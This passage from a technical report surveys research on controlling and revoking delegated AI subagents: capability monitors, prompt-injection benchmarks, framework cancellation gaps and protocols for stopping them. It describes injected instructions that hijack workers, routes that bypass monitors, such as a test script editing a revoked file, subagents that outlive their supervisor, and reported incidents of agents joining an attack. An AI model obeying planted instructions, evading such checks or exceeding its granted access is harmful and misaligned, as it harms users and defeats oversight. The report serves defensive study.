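where *h* is the agent that holds the grant, *p* is its purpose, *L* is the set of data labels the agent may handle (such as "confidential contract"), *O* is the set of operations, *S* is the set of destinations, *d* is how many more times the grant can be passed on, and *r* records whether someone has revoked it.

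The monitor allows an action only if the right agent proposes it, the action serves the stated purpose, and its operation, data labels and destination are in the granted sets. Every grant further up the chain must also still be active. A child's grant must fit within its parent's in each of these respects and have a smaller *d*. Revoking a grant revokes everything below it, which is the wrong result for an agent with a second grantor, as the previous section explained.

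For example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent delegates the formatting to a worker. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send certain terms to an outside web address. The worker's grant lists only the user as a destination, so the monitor blocks the transfer. It also blocks the worker from creating a helper with permission to use that address, and from sending anything after the user has cancelled the task.

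*DelegateGuard* tests three kinds of violation: sending data outside, creating a child with a wider grant, and acting after revocation. Combining these with five office workflows and three places to hide the attacker's instruction (a tool's output, shared memory or a message from another agent) gives 45 attacked cases. Two small open models acted as the worker. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the monitor blocked every proposal.

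The models wrote their proposals as structured text, and no real tools ran. Every attack was a request for something the grant plainly lacked, so any correct implementation of the rules had to block it, as the paper acknowledges. The 42 and the 44 are the more useful numbers because they show that these models followed the planted instruction almost every time. Telling the worker to ignore such instructions would therefore have been poor protection.

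A second study let agents built on Qwen2.5-7B exchange free-form messages over several turns. When the monitor refused an action, the agent learned of the refusal and could revise its plan once. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs (84.4%) without the monitor and in 9 of 45 (20%) with it. All 45 runs without an attack completed their task. Agents didn't always change their plans after a refusal. In one of the email runs, the agent tried again to send the data to the same outside address, and the monitor refused again.

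### Leaks through a permitted destination

All nine remaining leaks occurred in the code-review workflow, where the monitor failed to prevent a leak in any of the nine attacks. The worker in this workflow has to post a review comment that outsiders can read, so a hijacked worker can put the details of an undisclosed vulnerability in a comment it is allowed to post.

*DelegateGuard* proves a general limit, as Proposition 1, on monitors that check the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but not the content or size of the message. If some grant allows messages to a destination that outsiders can read, any such monitor will permit some run in which a secret leaves through that destination.

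The proof takes a harmless message that the monitor permits and replaces its text with the secret, leaving everything else the same. The text isn't one of the monitor's inputs, so the monitor must permit the new message too, and anyone watching the destination can read the secret.

The proposition that "arbitrary secret content" can escape is a little too strong, because "everything else" in the proof includes the data labels. If labels were reliable, a secret whose label the grant excludes would change the monitor's inputs, and the monitor could refuse it. The paper is inconsistent about who attaches the labels. In its design, trusted software does, and workers can't remove them, but one of its tests assumes that workers declare their own.

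Even reliable labels would not have prevented the leak in the code-review workflow, because the worker's grant has to include the vulnerability's label for the worker to do its job. Removing that label from the grant would stop the leak, but it would also block every useful comment if everything the worker writes after reading about the vulnerability inherits the label.

In simulated runs of the same workflows, a content filter that blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak. It also stopped 80% of the legitimate tasks, because it couldn't distinguish a leak from a summary the user had requested. *DelegateGuard* recommends keeping the capability check everywhere and adding a content check only where outsiders can read the result. A coordinator could also have its reviewer return a draft to the user, who would read it before posting it.

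Against 26 attacks designed to exploit both permitted and forbidden access, the capability monitor and a plain list of permitted destinations each let three leaks through. The monitor also blocked ten further actions that the list allowed, five of which came after a revocation and five of which sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. A list is enough if the only danger is data going to a destination that isn't permitted, but a harness that needs to withdraw a worker's access also has to record where that access came from.

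### Tokens for single calls

*AgentCap* issues a signed token for each tool call that its policy allows. The token names the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose, and it works for a short time and a limited number of calls. In a sample banking policy, a token for a payment lasts 30 seconds and can be used once. An agent can pass a token to a child in the same session, subject to these conditions:

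*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

The child gets the same action *a* and resource *r* as its parent. Its number of calls *b* and expiry time *e* can't exceed the parent's, and its remaining delegation depth *d* must be smaller. Because the action and resource can't change, the rule allows less narrowing than most of the designs in this report. A reviewer with a token for a directory couldn't use it to give a formatter access to only one file there. The rule compares each child only with its parent, so it doesn't by itself prevent several siblings from each getting the parent's full number of calls.

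A second check concerns where a value came from. If the recipient of a payment appears only in text that the policy treats as untrusted, the system refuses the payment, even when paying bills is part of the task. This would stop the false invoice in the earlier example, which a rule based on permissions alone allowed. It would also stop a genuine invoice unless the recipient appeared in a trusted source, such as the user's request or a list of approved suppliers.

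*AgentCap* reports results on 949 attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark and on 1,054 from InjecAgent, a similar one. The arrows show the change when the checks were switched on:

| Benchmark | Model | Successful attacks | User tasks completed under attack | Change in tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
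| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | −5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run through the benchmark. Only 51 InjecAgent tasks were free of attacks, so the 11.7-point drop amounts to six tasks. Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o only made the agent write a misleading answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others changed a value that the policy didn't protect or arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

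These reductions are large, but they are for agents working alone. The evidence on delegation comes from separate scripted scenarios, in which the system rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated token or reuse one in an unrelated session. These scenarios show that the code follows the rule above, but they involve no judgement by a model.

*AgentCap* can also revoke access automatically. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8. Every refused or abnormal action multiplies the score by 0.7, and every normal one closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. After three bad outcomes the score is 0.274, and the agent loses all its tokens. An attacker could shut down a subagent by planting instructions that lead it to make three forbidden requests. Even one refusal may disrupt its work, because the sample policy requires a score of 0.8 for a payment, and an agent that has dropped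 to 0.56 needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8.

### Histories, saved copies and warnings

A check gives the right answer after a revocation only if it has the right record. Besides models that kept their own notes, Choi and colleagues tested models that received an automatic extract of the events, at most 256 tokens long. They again used pairs of cases with opposite answers. Given only the extract, each of four open models got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When a trusted system also supplied the current decision, each got both right in 15 or 16 pairs. GPT-5.6 got both right in 30 of 32 pairs from the full history and in none from the extract.

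We can infer little about GPT-5.6 from the zero, because the two cases in each pair had produced identical extracts. Agents on long tasks often summarise their earlier work to save space, and the result does show that this can remove the details that distinguish one case from another.

Choi and colleagues then compared advice with enforcement. In each of two sets of 128 episodes, Qwen3.6 attempted eight unauthorised actions. All eight took effect when the system only advised the model, but none did when it checked each action against the exact record. The model's decisions were just as poor under enforcement, failing every pair in both sets. The episodes were synthetic, but they show why a harness shouldn't rely on a subagent to judge whether its own access has ended.

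Starting an agent from a saved copy can undo a revocation. Suppose a harness saves the reviewer on Monday, the coordinator revokes its access on Tuesday, and someone starts a new copy from Monday's save on Wednesday. If the copy keeps its old grants, it has access again. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that compares the saved grants with the current ones when it starts such a copy and drops any that have been revoked or have expired. A child that an agent starts in the ordinary way can also receive no more authority than its parent has.

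This runtime performed 119 tracked actions across 33 scripted tasks, and none was unauthorised. Zhang then removed the safeguards one at a time. Without the rule that narrows a forked agent's grants, 1 of 120 actions was unauthorised and only one of the 33 tasks became unsafe, so the suite barely tests the rule that matters most for subagents. Twelve runs with a real model were all safe, but they covered software maintenance, browsing, research and data analysis and did not target chains of delegation.

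A coordinator may also suspect an agent without wanting to cancel its work. *Agent-ZTA* proposes leaving the original grants in place and temporarily reducing what the affected agents can do with them. Suppose a user delegates to agent A, A to B, and B to C. If a monitoring system reports that A may be compromised, the policy could let C continue reading but stop it from writing. A warning about C could restrict B too, but only in the work that depends on C. If a required status report is missing or out of date, the system refuses the action. *Agent-ZTA* works through several such cases on paper, without running an experiment, and labels them as "not empirical measurements".

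### How many chains the experiments contained

Among these experiments, only *DelegateGuard* put live models in a chain and attacked them. The tests of PORTICO and the benchmark runs of *AgentCap* each involved a single agent. The child processes in Zhang's safety tests follow scripts, and the chains in Choi and colleagues' tests are records that a model answers questions about.

Its multi-turn study covered three arrangements equally: a single worker, a chain of orchestrator, planner and executor, and a group of agents with shared memory. The chain was therefore tested in 15 attacked runs, all using a 7-billion-parameter model. A further test connected the monitor to LangGraph and used models of up to 72 billion parameters. Leaks again came only from code review.

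The chain had a depth of two, the same as the coordinator, reviewer and formatter in this report's example and one level below Claude Code's default limit. *AgentCap* timed the checks on a three-level chain, at about 0.15 milliseconds, but didn't attack it. Depth matters little to the monitors, since the induction proof covers chains of any length, but it may matter a good deal to the models. Each extra agent is another place where a restriction can be left out of a message, or where one agent can be persuaded to do something for another. These experiments can't show how quickly such problems grow with depth.

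The experiments also leave out much of what spawning involves in practice. In the formal model of *When Child Inherits*, a child starts with a set of capabilities, a memory setting and a lifespan. *Inside the Scaffold* found five coding agents that can start subagents, each in a different way. OpenCode, for example, assigns each subagent a role with fixed tool permissions. Gemini CLI gives a subagent that has run out of time one last turn to produce its output. A harness that revokes access at the deadline would need a rule for that last turn. None of the experiments passed work through any of these five systems.

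### Who wrote the policies

The researchers wrote the policies for their own systems, and most of them also wrote the tasks and attacks. *AgentCap* is more convincing because other people designed its benchmarks and its policies were final before the tests began. Even so, its policies were based on descriptions of the same tools and user tasks that appeared in the tests, and a company deploying an agent doesn't have a list of everything its users will ask for.

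Small mistakes in a policy can let attacks through or block legitimate work. When *DelegateGuard* added one outside web address to the grants as a convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The monitor still blocked the 15 that came after a revocation. Other mistakes, such as leaving out the permission to send a result, let no attack through but blocked every legitimate task.

Another model may write a subagent's policy, because the coordinator often chooses a subagent's access when starting it. The nearest evidence on how this affects performance is a comparison between *AgentCap* and Progent, in which the model writes its own policy for each task. On AgentDojo under attack, GPT-4o completed 59.64% of the user tasks with Progent and 74.88% with *AgentCap*'s hand-written policies. The model's policies often permitted only the values it had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls that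 used others. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to who wrote the policies. But it suggests that a coordinator told to grant as little access as possible may grant too little for the work.

### Actions that miss the check

All these systems assume complete mediation, meaning that no action can reach its target without passing the check. A result of zero therefore means that no forbidden action got through the monitor, but it does not rule out ways around it. *DelegateGuard* needs separate network rules to stop workers from opening their own connections. Zhang built detailed controls for Git, but notes that an agent with permission to run an interpreter could use it to call Git with the user's full privileges.

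Coding agents make this assumption hard to meet, because running tests means running code. In PORTICO's timeout example, the agent can edit `tests/test_api.py` and run it. After the monitor has withdrawn access to `src/serialization.py`, the agent could write a test that opens and changes that file. The monitor would detect only a permitted edit and a permitted test run. A sandbox could stop this only if its limits changed whenever the grants did. PORTICO leaves the sandbox fixed, and its guarantees don't cover actions that bypass its tool interface. A small model that merely repeats a planted instruction is unlikely to find this route, but a more capable one might.

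PORTICO's tests handled one request at a time, so no action was in progress when a grant closed. Santos-Grueiro says that a system handling several requests at once would have to check the handle again immediately before each action takes effect. Otherwise, it would have the same race condition that model checkers found in the caretaker.

Zhu and Wang used simulated services to test what happens to work that is already scheduled when its authority ends. The late action still went through in two runs that relied on cancelling the task, and in one that withdrew the authority at its source without notifying the service. It failed in two runs where the service had also been told to reject the old authority, and in two more that involved a restart or a leftover process. These results support the earlier point that the service itself has to check the grant.

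## What agent frameworks and incidents show about stopping subagents

To stop an agent, most developers rely on controls built into the framework, such as an approval step, a cancel command or a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these controls in six frameworks and found that in all six, some actions still took effect after a control should have stopped them. An action is a late effect if it takes effect after someone has cancelled the task or withdrawn the grant that authorized it.

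### Four conditions for a stop

Khan judges each control by one of four conditions:

1. **Approval:** while a run is waiting for a decision, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
2. **Rejection:** a rejected action never takes effect.
3. **Resumption:** each action takes effect at most once, even if the framework repeats earlier steps when it resumes.
4. **Cancellation and timeout:** once the caller has learned that the run has stopped, none of its actions takes effect.

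An action takes effect once the tool can no longer undo it, for example when the tool hands an email over for delivery. A tool can therefore keep computing after a cancellation and still meet the fourth condition, as long as it changes nothing outside itself.

No framework formally guarantees these conditions. Khan infers them from the names of the controls and from documentation such as LangGraph's, which describes pausing the whole graph of steps. Khan leaves the developers to say whether each gap is a bug or a design choice, but someone who clicks "reject" will probably expect the first two conditions to hold.

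The main tests used no language model. Each was a tiny workflow of ordinary functions that logged their effects, so the results show what a framework permits but not how often it happens.

### Acting while another branch waits

Suppose the coordinator asks the user to approve merging a change, and in the same step a publisher on a parallel branch emails users about the new release. The framework pauses the merge but not the publisher, so the email has already gone out by the time the user can reject the merge.

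Khan found this failure in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action: the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no approval step to test.

A faster decision wouldn't help, because in the failing runs the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver the user's answer. Khan measured this in LangGraph with 1,000 randomly generated workflows. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that followed the approval on its own branch.

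A developer can therefore avoid the problem by asking for approval before the branches split, though this means less work runs in parallel. Alternatively, the developer can require a separate approval before every consequential action, but frameworks have had trouble with several approvals pending at once.

### The 215 leaks

Khan then tested whether live models trigger the failure. Four models each attempted three tasks 100 times. A run qualified if the model requested a consequential action and a harmless lookup in the same turn. A LangGraph workflow then ran the consequential action alongside a branch waiting for approval.

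| Model | Actions that took effect during the pause, of 300 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

In total, 215 of 1,200 runs qualified. When the same actions had to pass through an external gate, none took effect.

The models determined only whether the calls came together. Khan's workflow put the approval and the consequential action on separate branches, so a leak was certain whenever they did. If both had been on the same branch, the action would have waited and only the lookup would have run. Khan also chose tasks that tend to produce calls together. The 215 runs show that a real model's output can lead to this failure, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is in ordinary use.

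Other tests suggest that this depends on the task. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark written by others, GPT-4o and Claude made 71 sets of calls that included a consequential action, and none of those sets included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o combined two consequential actions in 9 of its 52 sets, while Claude never did. But on tasks Khan wrote with two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying people, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also get a model to request a consequential action alongside lookups. After reading a support ticket with a planted refund request, GPT-4o asked for the refund and the lookups together in 95 of 100 runs.

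### Actions that land after a cancellation or timeout

Khan also cancelled runs while a tool was working on a separate thread, a common way to run slow operations. In all five Python frameworks, the tool's action still took effect after the caller had been told the run was cancelled. Tools written to pause and check for cancellation stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even those tools finished their work, because JavaScript cannot interrupt a promise, the object that represents an unfinished operation.

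Time limits produced more varied results. With LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework, the action took effect after the caller had received a timeout error. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the action finished. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejects a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so the developer at least learns about the problem in advance.

Both versions of LangGraph repeated actions when they resumed after an approval. They restart the paused step from its beginning, so any action placed before the approval request happens twice. LangGraph's documentation mentions this behaviour. The other three frameworks with an approval step record completed work and don't repeat it.

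Khan also tested Temporal, a system that records each completed step so that a program can recover from a crash. Temporal prevented the duplicates, but a parallel branch still acted during a pause. A cancelled tool completed its action unless it regularly checked in with Temporal, because Temporal delivers cancellations through those check-ins.

### Thirteen public reports

Khan found 13 reports of such failures that other developers had filed in the public issue trackers of LangGraph, its JavaScript version and LlamaIndex. Six describe work that was repeated after being resumed. Two describe work that continued after being cancelled, one of them in a LangGraph workflow nested inside another, much like a subagent. The other five describe frameworks mishandling several approvals at once.

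None of those five reports describes an action taking effect while someone was deciding on another. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because an operator might not notice it or might blame the tool. The collection can't show how often any of the failures happen, and it is skewed towards LangGraph, which has the largest issue tracker.

### An external gate

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release every action before a tool carries it out. Each action has a run identifier and a key, and the key stays the same if the framework repeats the action. The gate's main rule looks like this in JavaScript:

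```js
function submit(run, key, needsApproval) {
  const id = JSON.stringify([run, key]);
  if (cancelled.has(run)) return "refused: cancelled";
  if (released.has(id))   return "refused: duplicate";
  if (rejected.has(id))   return "refused: rejected";
  if (needsApproval || pending.has(id)) {
    pending.add(id);
    return "held";
  }
  released.add(id);
  return "release";
}
```

A short wrapper around each tool calls `submit` and acts only if the result is "release". When the user decides, the gate moves the action from `pending` to `released` or `rejected`. Cancelling a run adds the run to `cancelled` and discards its held actions. An early version could release a held action twice if the tool submitted it again without requesting approval. Khan's randomised tests found this bug, and the check for `pending.has(id)` prevents it.

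In the earlier example, the gate would also hold the publisher's email if the developer had marked it as needing approval. The publisher could keep reading files in the meantime, because the gate holds individual actions and leaves the branches running.

The gate adds little delay. In 20 customer-service episodes with automatic approval, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change. Saving each decision to disk, so that cancellations survive a crash, typically takes 7 to 11 milliseconds. The Python wrapper is 22 lines long and requires no changes to the framework, though finding every tool that needs it will probably take longer than writing it.

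SoundGate works only if every tool action passes through it (complete mediation), so a single unwrapped tool can still act after a cancellation. On Linux, a developer can have the operating system block a tool's network connections to anything except the gate and restrict where it writes files, so that a forgotten wrapper causes a visible error. If the gate is unavailable, the wrappers block all actions, including legitimate ones.

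The gate cancels by run and does not record which run started another. If the reviewer and the formatter have separate run identifiers, cancelling the reviewer's run does not affect the formatter, so the harness must give them a shared identifier or cancel both runs.

A cancellation may also arrive after the gate has released an action but before the tool performs it. This is the same kind of race that model checkers found in the forwarder. Khan acknowledges that the gate can't recall an action already on its way to an outside service.

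### Why revoking a token does not end a task

Stopping a task is harder when it has spread across several companies' services. MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, and A2A, a protocol through which agents assign one another tasks, both treat cancellation as cooperative, meaning that the caller asks the other side to stop the task and the other side tries to do so. A successful reply confirms that the other side received the request, but the work may continue.

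Zhu and Wang illustrate the problem with a remote worker that serves two independent roots of authority, A and B. While working for A, it puts a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The controller then cancels A's task, gets a successful reply, revokes A's token and detects that the local process has exited.

The queue still holds the message, and a worker that picks it up can turn the reservation into a completed transaction. Revoking the token doesn't prevent this if the outside service checks the token only when it accepts the reservation.

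Shutting down the worker would stop the transaction, but also the work that B authorised. If the worker continues, it might finish A's job under B's authority. VERA's rule can show that the worker should remain authorised through B, but it doesn't account for the message or the reservation.

### Closing every route from one root

Zhu and Wang's protocol aims for what they call root-scoped quiescence, a state in which nothing can use the withdrawn authority to cause a new effect. Work under other roots may continue. In outline, it works like this:

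1. **Retire the current period.** Each root's authority belongs to a numbered period. A central ledger marks A's period 1 as retired and moves the root to period 2. In the same operation it fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent under period 1. From then on, nobody can issue or delegate authority under period 1.
2. **Fence each destination.** Every service that can carry out an action for A installs a fence, a rule that rejects any later request made under period 1. The service records the fence and incoming requests in a single order, so there is no need to compare clocks between companies. An action accepted before the fence stands, and the service issues a receipt for it.
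3. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message on the fixed list must have exactly one final outcome: a known piece of work accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it passed an enforced deadline.
4. **Move independently authorised work.** If B separately authorises the same operation, the work can switch to B's current authority. The switch requires a fresh authorisation decision and can't widen what the work may do.
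5. **Combine the evidence.** A verifier checks signed reports from all the services and gives one of three answers.

Retiring the period is not enough by itself, because the worker could still present a request it had prepared earlier. Fences aren't enough either, because two services can both have empty queues while a message is travelling between them, and the work it carries may create further obligations at its destination. The protocol matches individual identifiers instead of counting messages, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out in a count.

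The verifier's results amount to "stopped", "not stopped" and "unknown". The result is "not stopped" if the verifier finds any live work or unaccounted-for message under the retired period, even when other evidence is missing. If it finds neither but some evidence is absent or contradictory, the result is "unknown". A timeout never changes either result to "stopped".

In the example, the outside service's fence would reject the worker's attempt to complete A's reservation. If B had independently authorised the same transaction, the worker could complete it after an explicit switch. Its other work for B would continue in either case.

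### The seventeen tests

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 cases, including the seven late-action runs mentioned in the previous section. Every outcome matched the one they had specified in advance:

| Test | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task and do nothing else | 2 | Late action accepted |
| Retire the period without a fence | 1 | Late action accepted, "not stopped" |
| Retire the period and install a fence | 2 | Late action rejected, "stopped" |
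| Do the same, then restart or use a process opened earlier | 2 | Late action rejected, "stopped" |
| Accept two actions before the fence | 1 | Receipt for each, "stopped" |
| Move work to another root | 1 | Work continues, "stopped" |
| Leave work unfinished or a message in transit | 2 | "Not stopped" |
| Include an opaque service or omit a fence | 2 | "Unknown" |
| Present one root where two are required | 1 | Request rejected |
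| Report an unregistered message or reopen a settled one | 2 | Attempt rejected |
| Repeat a request for a certificate, then alter it | 1 | Same certificate returned, altered requests rejected |

In the cancellation-only, period-only and fenced tests, the worker had scheduled the same kind of action before anyone intervened, so the comparison is good evidence that the fence stopped the action. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 falsified records of the tests.

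The tests show that the program follows the protocol's rules, but not whether real MCP, A2A or OAuth services can supply the evidence it needs.

### Services that reveal too little

A service is opaque for this purpose if nobody outside can check its remaining work, install a fence or rely on the work to expire. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can always tell correctly whether such a service still holds a pending action, because the service could look exactly the same from outside either way. The verifier therefore has to answer "unknown".

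A single opaque service prevents a certificate for the whole task, and so does a lost connection until it is restored. A coordinator could route its requests to an opaque service through a gateway with its own fence, which would block later requests. The status of any requests the gateway had already passed on would remain unknown until the service reported a final result.

A certificate covers only the services on the fixed list, so a subagent with an unlisted route to a service could still act. The certificate also doesn't mean that the task succeeded or that anyone has undone its earlier effects. If a coordinator must be able to prove that a task has stopped, the choice of services matters before any subagent starts.

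### Checking the tool but not the arguments

Stopping a subagent promptly matters less if its tools already limit the harm it can do. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default they don't check whether the agent is authorised to use the particular values it puts in a call, such as a payment amount or account number.

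Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the result with a mock payment system. A script supplied a tool call of the kind a hijacked model might make, changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code acted as a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. It carried out the call because the tool existed and the account number was in the right format.

A developer can add a check to these frameworks. Mellafe Zuvic's version, ScopeGate, compares each call with rules the model can't change, including verified accounts and spending limits. It refused the payout to the attacker's account. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around the rules and all 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that could revise its approach after each refusal. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls in the test. A forwarder that takes no account number and always uses the verified one would also have stopped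 the payout attack.

Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the rules may come from a model's output. This is a problem when a coordinator writes its subagents' permissions, because an injected instruction could influence the permissions as well as the calls. CapScope limits the damage by fixing a ceiling on those permissions before the coordinator reads anything.

In tests of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of attacks on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. A coordinator that runs its subagents on a cheaper model may therefore need stricter checks on them than on itself.

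### Subagents that outlive their supervisor

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends planning for failures such as subagents continuing without supervision after their supervisor has stopped. It also recommends that interrupting the supervisor interrupt its subagents.

In the agent system *AgentEvolver* (2026), a parent stops its children and waits for them to finish cleaning up before it reports its own exit. A child in its normal loop still has to cooperate with the stop, so one that doesn't respond could delay its parent's exit.

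Other systems deliberately keep agents running after the user leaves. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a background program owns every session, including those of subagents, and the sessions continue when the user disconnects. Claude Code sessions started from its overview screen also keep running after the user closes the screen, according to Anthropic's *agent view*. This is useful for long tasks, but it means users can't withdraw an agent's authority by closing a window.

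Restarting the software may not stop a subagent either. According to OpenClaw's documentation, recently interrupted subagents resume automatically when its gateway, the program that runs them, restarts. The harness then has to check the subagent's current grants, as with the saved copies in the previous section. OpenClaw also stops counting a run as active if it has no recorded end after two hours, or after its configured time limit plus a short grace period, whichever is longer. A subagent missing from the list of active runs may therefore still be running.

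Ordinary programs started by an agent can also keep running after the agent stops. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes four test processes that ran for 19 to more than 25 hours after the agent's session. In *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal*, another user reports that processes for finished subagents stayed open in Cursor's terminal but closed normally in the Mac's own terminal. These individual bug reports don't show how common the problem is, but they describe processes that a harness could miss if it tracked only conversations with the model. To stop a subagent completely, the harness also has to end the processes that the subagent started and block their access to outside services.

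### The July 2026 incidents

In two incidents in July 2026, operators had not properly limited what their agents could reach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated communicated through a shared internal service, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents at the institute that had broader internet access than their task required and took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs.

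A list of the OpenAI agents' permissions would have included the shared service without showing that it connected them to one another. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert, but by then some agents had used material that an earlier agent had left on a public website. AISI now plans to justify each grant of internet access and to monitor its tests while they run.
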